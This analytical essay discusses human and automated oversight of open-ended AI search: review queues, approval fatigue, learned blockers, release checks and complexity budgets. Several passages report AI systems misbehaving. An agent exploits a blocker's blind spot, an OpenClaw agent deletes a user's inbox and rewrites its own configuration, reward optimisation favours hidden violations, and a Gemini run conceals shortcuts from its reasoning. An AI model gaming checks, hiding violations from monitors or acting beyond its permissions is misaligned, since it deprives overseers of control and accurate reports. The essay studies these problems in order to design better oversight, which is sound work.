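People who work with coding agents seem to rely more on vetoes as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual.

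### The arithmetic of a queue

Let *N* be the number of proposals per day, *m* the minutes per review, *R* the number of reviewers and *h* the hours each of them spends reviewing. If the reviewers can't keep up, the share of proposals that must wait or go unreviewed is

$$u = 1-\frac{60\,h\,R}{m\,N}$$

With 1,000 proposals a day, five reviewers get through 300, so *u* is 70%. If the search pauses for approval, it runs at 30% of its normal speed. If it keeps proposing, the queue reaches 7,000 tasks after ten days, and a task that joins it then waits more than 23 days. By that time, a task that was just within the agents' reach may have become trivial and lost its value, even if reviewers approve it.

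More reviewers would clear the queue but wouldn't remove the delay at each step. If a discovery needs 50 tasks, each built from the one before, and every approval takes a day, the search will take at least 50 days to reach it.

Grouping similar tasks reduces the work. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 tasks fall into 40 groups of 20, and a reviewer reads two tasks from each group before deciding on the whole group. That takes 480 minutes. The other 200 tasks are unlike any others, so each is reviewed individually, which takes 1,200 minutes. The total is 1,680 minutes. Five reviewers have 1,800 minutes, so the queue disappears.

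The unusual tasks now take up 71% of the reviewers' time, although they are only a fifth of the proposals. If the search becomes more inventive and 300 tasks fit no group, the work rises to 2,220 minutes and a queue forms again. Grouping therefore helps least when the search produces many unusual tasks, which is what its designers want.

Reviewing only a sample of each group can also miss isolated dangers. If one task in a group of 20 is dangerous, a reviewer who reads two has a 10% chance of seeing it. If ten are dangerous, the chance of seeing at least one is 76%, but rejecting the whole group also removes ten harmless tasks.

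### When human choice speeds up a search

People can also help a search find things. On Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, visitors saw 15 images at a time and selected the ones they liked. The program then produced altered copies of their selections. Visitors could publish an image for others to breed further. They had no common goal, but they bred a recognisable butterfly in 90 generations and a skull in 74.

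Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, recall giving the same evolutionary algorithm the skull as its target. It failed to reproduce the skull in all twenty attempts of 30,000 generations each. They attribute this to deception, because the intermediate images didn't resemble the final one.

They then tried human selection on the two mazes from Lehman and Stanley's experiments. A screen showed the paths of 12 robots. The user picked the promising ones and chose whether to breed from them directly, start a short novelty search from them, or optimise them for reaching the goal. Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms each solved both mazes five times, giving 30 runs per maze. Each automated method also had 30 runs.

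| Method | Average trials, medium maze | Average trials, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Human choice with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Reward for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Reward for nearness to the goal | 55,066 | 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

Users made only about 30 choices per run, or roughly one for every 230 trials. A run on the hard maze took 402 seconds on average, including the time users spent thinking, while novelty search alone took 3.5 times as long.

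The users may have had an advantage because they could see the way through the maze. To test this, Woolley and Stanley added a reward for following the correct route, but the search still needed more than three times as many trials. They think people also noticed signs that are hard to write into a score, such as needless loops in a robot's path. They may be right, but mazes are unusually easy to judge by eye, and the study had only six users.

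The people in the experiment also had an easier job than an approver. They picked a few good candidates from a small menu, and a poor choice wasted some of their time. An approver has to keep danger out, and so can't ignore the other candidates. The experiment is good evidence for letting people steer a search, but it provides little evidence about requiring their permission at every step.

Even steering a search is tiring, and Woolley and Stanley cite an estimate that a person typically lasts only 10 to 20 generations in one session. Searches on Picbreeder went further because visitors continued one another's work.

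### Training a model to take over from the reviewer

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human approval of single actions. For about four and a half hours, a person watched an agent learn a slowed-down Atari video game and blocked any action that would cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking once the game ran at full speed.

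In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it meant shooting one's own barriers. Agents that were blocked from these actions learned both games well without a single catastrophe. Agents that were only penalized for catastrophes never stopped causing them. In these two games, blocking prevented the harm without visibly impairing learning.

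In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Preventing it was harder because an agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of that level. An early Blocker worked until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner to die, a position the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. Some of the human labels were also wrong. Correcting them took 20 minutes, and retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels cut the death rate to a twentieth. The final rate was 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

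To estimate the labour for other tasks, Saunders and colleagues multiply three numbers:

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here *t*<sub>human</sub> is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and *N*<sub>cat</sub> is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 is about four and a half hours. The total was low because an untrained agent often attempts catastrophes. An agent that had already learned to avoid most of them would attempt one in about 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year.

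A careful agent provides few examples of what to forbid, which makes its reviewers' work harder to automate. Open-ended search adds to the problem because it keeps producing new kinds of task, each of which may need its own examples.

### Approval without scrutiny

The calculations for the four designs assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. The best recent evidence on how carefully people review comes from coding agents, which ask permission before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

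Anthropic arranged a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

The testers' own projects were not at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for its classifier, so careful owners of important systems may do much better. But the decline during a session is what one would expect if people stop reading.

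If task reviewers tired in the same way, having them read fewer tasks could protect just as well. If 10 of 1,000 tasks were dangerous, reviewers who read all 1,000 and caught 5% of the dangerous ones would stop 0.5 on average. Reviewers who read a random 300 would see 3 dangerous tasks on average, and if they caught 17% of those, they would stop 0.51. They would stop more if they read the riskiest 300 instead of a random 300.

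Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. They may reject a plan because it won't do what they want rather than because it is unsafe, but the difference suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones. A new task is more like a plan than a command, which is a reason to ask people to approve new tasks.

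### Review as the bottleneck

Queues for human review have already appeared in software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had set out to double its output of code changes with AI. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

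The firm closed the gap partly with more human review but mostly by moving review to automated tools. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes written with AI took about 20% longer than comparable changes to get from the first human review to acceptance.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would miss defects that nobody had noticed yet. Automated tools may therefore be able to replace much of the human review of ordinary software, but the result is less reassuring for dangers that are rare and severe.

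Human review is least common where one person runs many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source AI projects. About 80% of changes written without AI were reviewed by someone other than the author. For operators of agent fleets, the rate fell below 30%, but their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, so the agents account for only part of the gap.

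AI is also moving bottlenecks to later stages of scientific research, according to *AI in Science*, a survey of more than 600 scientists by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026). Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Where experiments are the bottleneck, human approval may slow research very little. A laboratory that can test only 20 ideas a day loses nothing if reviewers approve 60, provided they don't reject the best ones.

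### Preference for the familiar

Reviewers may reject the best ideas because they are unusual. Extra staff can reduce delays but can't solve this problem, because even experts can take a long time to see what a new idea is worth. Ecoffet and colleagues note that for many years AI researchers couldn't tell how much potential deep neural networks had, although today's language models are built on them. Someone who approves new tasks for a search has to judge them before there are any results.

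It is uncertain how strongly such reviewers would prefer familiar tasks, but even a mild preference compounds along a chain of stepping stones. If reviewers approve 95% of familiar tasks and 70% of unfamiliar ones, they would approve every step of a ten-step route about 60% of the time when the steps are familiar, but only about 3% of the time when they are unfamiliar. A search can try other routes, but reviewers with the same taste may block those as well.

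In Picbreeder, one interested visitor was enough to keep a line of images going. If three reviewers each independently approve 70% of unfamiliar tasks, and a task needs only one approval, 97% of those tasks get through and a route of ten such tasks is approved in full 76% of the time. The same rule would be reckless for screening dangerous tasks. If each reviewer recognises a dangerous task 90% of the time, at least one of the three would still approve it 27% of the time.

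Designers can ask reviewers separately whether a new task is interesting and whether it is safe. Approval could require every reviewer to consider the task safe, but only one, or none, to find it interesting. This would work only if reviewers don't reject tasks as unsafe just because they look strange.

### Learned reviewers and steps that are hard to undo

Automated reviewers shorten the queue of tasks awaiting human approval. Sheth and colleagues suggest a layered arrangement in which cheap monitors screen everything and pass worrying cases to more capable or more costly supervisors. Some programmers already work this way. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers used AI to decide which changes deserved a closer look.

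Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier version of the company's classifier, a fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage rechecked every blocked action and reduced this to 0.4%. But the two stages together missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

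A wrongly blocked action doesn't have to prevent a discovery. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, it has to ask a person. An open-ended search could likewise revise a rejected task instead of dropping it.

A learned reviewer removes most of the delay, but if people rejected odd tasks in its training data, it will probably reject them too, much as models that judge interestingness tend to follow present taste. It is also least reliable on tasks unlike its examples, which are the tasks novelty search looks for. The agent in Road Runner needed 16 million frames to find, by chance, a position where the Blocker failed. A search that rewards unusual behaviour might find such positions sooner.

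Saunders and colleagues suggest calling a person only when the agent comes near a known danger or enters an unfamiliar situation. That would save a lot of labour in a game with a limited number of rooms. In an open-ended search, nearly everything is meant to be unfamiliar, so novelty alone would trigger review too often.

A rule based on whether a step can be undone is more stable. Anthropic's system lets an agent read files freely and edit files inside its project without a check, because developers can restore earlier versions. The classifier checks commands and other actions with more potential for harm, and Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

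Under this rule, an open-ended search system could write tasks, store them and try them in a sandbox without waiting. It would need a person's approval before ordering chemicals, messaging a stranger or sending a command to a machine. While a request was pending, the system could keep designing variants of the task and discard them if the request was denied. The 50-step discovery would then take 50 days only if every step had to act on the outside world.

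Some steps are harder to undo than they look. Training on a task changes an agent, and its descendants may inherit the new skill. Designers can restore an earlier copy if they have kept one, but they lose everything else the agent has learned since. They also cannot make people forget a dangerous design they have already read. A person has to approve any task that might produce such a design before the search starts work on it, even though nothing has left the sandbox yet.

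## Restricting what is released instead of what is explored

Few artifacts are so dangerous that nobody should even make them. For the rest, designers can let the search run freely in a sandbox and check only the artifacts that somebody wants to use or publish. The search then keeps all its stepping stones, including harmful ones.

### One search under two kinds of check

Suppose a search proposes 10,000 artifacts, 200 of them harmful, and builds each one unless something stops it. People want to release 120 of the artifacts: 100 harmless discoveries and 20 harmful artifacts that they mistake for discoveries. Thirty of the harmless discoveries have one harmful ancestor each. A checker recognises 90% of harmful artifacts, wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones, and takes 6 minutes per check.

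The checker examines every proposal before the search builds it under an exploration limit, but only the 120 candidates for release under a release check.

| Arrangement | Discoveries released | Harmful artifacts built | Harmful artifacts released | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| Exploration limit | 69 | 20 | 2 | 1,000 hours |
| Release check | 95 | 200 | 2 | 12 hours |

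The exploration limit loses 27 of the 30 discoveries with harmful ancestors, because the checker stops 90% of those ancestors. It also wrongly rejects about 4 of the remaining 73.

The loss could be much larger, because the checker can also wrongly reject a discovery's harmless ancestors, and these mistakes compound along a chain as they do with human reviewers. If each discovery comes at the end of a chain of ten artifacts, the search keeps only about 44 of the 100 discoveries, unless it finds other routes to the rest. A release check is applied only once to each discovery, so its mistakes don't compound in this way.

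The drawback of the release check is that the search still builds all 200 harmful artifacts, and the 198 that are not released could get out through theft or accident. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, about two more escape on average, compared with 0.2 under the exploration limit. The designers gain 26 discoveries and accept about 1.8 extra escapes. That is a good trade if the harmful artifacts are faulty game levels, but it would be terrible for pathogens.

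### When a check at the exit is enough

A release check can replace an exploration limit if three conditions hold:

1. Building and testing the artifacts harms nobody.
2. People can hold back a harmful artifact for as long as necessary.
3. The checker can recognise the harm.

A search for game levels meets all three conditions. Agents that act on the outside world while they explore do not meet the first. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that was working in a user's real email account and had been told to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed it and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. A check on the agent's finished work would have come too late to save the emails.

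### Published and withheld results in cryptography

The second condition is hardest to meet when the artifact is knowledge. Two recent sets of results in cryptography show how findings that are safe to publish differ from those that are dangerous to possess.

Lattice cryptography hides secrets in high-dimensional grids that are easy to navigate with a key and very hard to navigate without one. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic shared an internal Claude model's results on lattices with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes the group as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. Anthropic published the results two weeks later, on the same day as CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

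The main result is an algorithm for quantum computers that attacks certain structured lattices, the family behind the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Each lattice consists of components of size *n*. With a fixed number of components, the running time grows roughly as

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

An attack that takes *n*<sup>log<sub>2</sub> *n*</sup> steps needs 2<sup>64</sup> steps when *n* is 256 and 2<sup>81</sup> when *n* is 512, whereas one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs 2<sup>256</sup> and 2<sup>512</sup>. Larger components therefore add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

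These figures leave out the algorithm's enormous overheads. CIRG estimates that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards, and that older attacks need much less computation. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding components while keeping *n* at 256. The panel still expects researchers to improve the attack soon. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, to choose the highest security level each application can support, and to make individual schemes easy to replace.

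The review delayed publication by at least two weeks, during which rumours spread of a "bombshell" breakthrough in encryption. Since the attack is impractical, the delay probably prevented little direct harm. But readers got an independent assessment along with the results, and other researchers can now build on them. The results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which offer attackers less to exploit.

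On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. They found these weaknesses, which are unrelated to the lattice results, while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates.

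Someone could still steal unreleased findings. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US government asked AI companies to pause this line of work, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies complied. The request limited exploration, which makes sense if people can't be sure of keeping a result secret once they have it.

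The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that testing cryptography hard makes it stronger. The joint statement also cites her view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view because a pause at one of them would not have kept such knowledge from existing. But a pause could still delay an adversary who lacks the models to find the weaknesses and would have to steal them. Whether a pause helps depends largely on which kind of adversary is more likely.

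Secrecy gives organisations time to replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. However, ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) cites the National Security Agency as saying that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Upgrading a system doesn't protect data that adversaries have already copied.

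Withholding the methods also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can't check the findings or build on them, and people who hear only that a weakness exists may overreact or ignore it. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The size of the scientific loss is unknown, because only people with access to the findings can judge what others might have done with them.

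### Artifacts too new to judge

The third condition fails when nobody understands an artifact well enough to see what it could do. Filters have theoretical limits that follow from Rice's theorem, and people can learn and remember only so much. Hughes and colleagues argue that human technology stays open-ended for humans because people compress knowledge into forms they can remember collectively. An AI system with a larger memory might keep learning from new artifacts after people had stopped following them. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat human observers as the most important ones for safety.

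Automatic checking helps only where the property being checked has an exact definition. Lean could confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before people understood it, because Lean defines what counts as a correct proof. Most kinds of harm have no such definition. Sheth and colleagues add that language models can learn to mislead evaluators with persuasive but incorrect results, so evaluators may also misjudge an artifact that seems clear.

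Reviewers can refuse to release anything they don't understand. If they didn't understand 40 of the 95 discoveries that passed the release check in the example, they would release only 55. Those 40 are probably among the most novel, so this policy would withhold much of what makes the search worth running. But the loss may be temporary, because people can release the withheld discoveries once they understand them, and the search can use them as stepping stones in the meantime. If an exploration limit had blocked those discoveries at the proposal stage, the search would never have produced them for people to reconsider.

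### Checks that the search adapts to

If designers use the same checker inside the search, by penalizing the artifacts it flags or generating no variants from them, the search produces fewer harmful artifacts at first. But it also selects for harmful artifacts that the checker misses.

Suppose 1,000 programs in an archive are harmful, and a checker detects 900 of them by a telltale piece of code. If it screens programs only before release, it stops those 900 and misses 100. If it instead screens programs before they reproduce, the only harmful ones left are the 100 without that code, and their descendants may lack it too. If their harmful behaviour also earns high scores, so that their number doubles each round, there will be 1,600 after four rounds, and the checker might detect none of them.

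An agent trained by reward faces a similar incentive. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn rewards for completing tasks and receive penalties when an imperfect monitor catches a safety violation. If a violation brings an extra reward *g*, the monitor catches it with probability *q*, and the penalty is *f*, violating the rule pays when

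$$g-qf>0$$

For example, suppose a violation earns the agent 10 units of extra reward, and the penalty for being caught is 15. If the monitor catches 80% of violations, a violation loses the agent 2 units on average. If the agent learns to hide violations so that the monitor catches only 50%, a violation gains it 2.5 units on average. More training can therefore make the agent less safe. Baum acknowledges that a better monitor helps, but expects the agent and the monitor's designers to keep trying to outdo each other.

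Google saw something like this while training a model. As Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote while reasoning. A shortcut here means a way to score well without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

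| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are reliable, the number of shortcuts rose from 1,000 at the start to 1,260 by the end, and the number missing from the model's reasoning rose from 112 to about 459. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that shortcuts had become much rarer.

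In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Keeping checks of the reasoning outside training makes it more likely that the reasoning will still reveal a problem.

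Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why traits spread during training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An open-ended system that keeps inventing tasks might therefore be especially likely to learn how to satisfy its graders, including any check built into its training.

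A release check can also influence the search unintentionally. If people test released drugs and send the results back, the search has more data on the drugs that passed and may breed from them more often. The check also influences the search if designers adjust the search whenever the checker blocks too much. To keep the check independent, designers can hide its verdicts from the search and keep a second checker that they never use to make adjustments.

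### Releasing AI models in stages

AI companies already check their models before release, although most of these models come from directed training, not open-ended search. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

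Most users therefore waited about two months for a model of this class, while the selected organisations could already use one for defence. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Its lead in exploiting flaws suggests that attackers could have gained a lot from immediate access. The number of attacks the delay prevented is unknown, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

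Google also released Gemini 4 Argon first to a select group of trusted security teams, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, so at least one valuable discovery didn't have to wait for general release. According to 智东西's *谷歌反击！Gemini 4 Argon性能比肩Astra，成本仅60%* (2026), Google planned to collect feedback and improve the safeguards, then gradually admit developers, companies and consumers.

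Designers can release an artifact in stages instead of publishing it outright or keeping it secret. They can first give it to people who are likely to use it well, and later allow everyone some of its uses. But a released model can produce new artifacts that nobody checked before its release. If the model runs on a company's own computers, the company can keep screening requests and can withdraw the model. Once the company publishes the model for download, it can't reliably do either.

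### Limiting how fast artifacts change

Checking artifacts before release may come too late if they have already become too complicated to judge. Sheth and colleagues therefore propose complexity budgets, which limit how quickly artifacts may change or how much each may differ from the one before it, to keep the search within what its overseers can follow. They would allow more exploration in art and games than in science or robotics, where failures could be severe or irreversible.

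Suppose reviewers can understand 50 changed lines of a program at a time, and designers limit each step to that amount. A change of 1,000 lines then takes at least 20 steps. The search can still reach programs of any size, so the limit doesn't violate Soros and Stanley's condition that complexity be unbounded.

The budget could still block some discoveries. Replacing a component might take 400 lines, and every partly replaced version might fail to run. A search that discards failed programs could then never make the replacement 50 lines at a time. It could if it kept the failed versions in a separate population, as Liapis and colleagues did with unplayable maps.

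A limit on each step also doesn't prevent gradual drift. Sheth and colleagues report that OpenClaw set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and that people noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. If the job had added five lines a night, each change would have been well within a 50-line budget. A budget that counted all changes since the last human review would have stopped it on the eleventh night.

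Nobody yet knows how much such budgets would reduce discovery, because Sheth and colleagues propose them without testing any. Designers would also need a better measure of complexity than the number of changed lines, because a budget based on lines would allow an agent to delete the one line that requires it to ask before acting.
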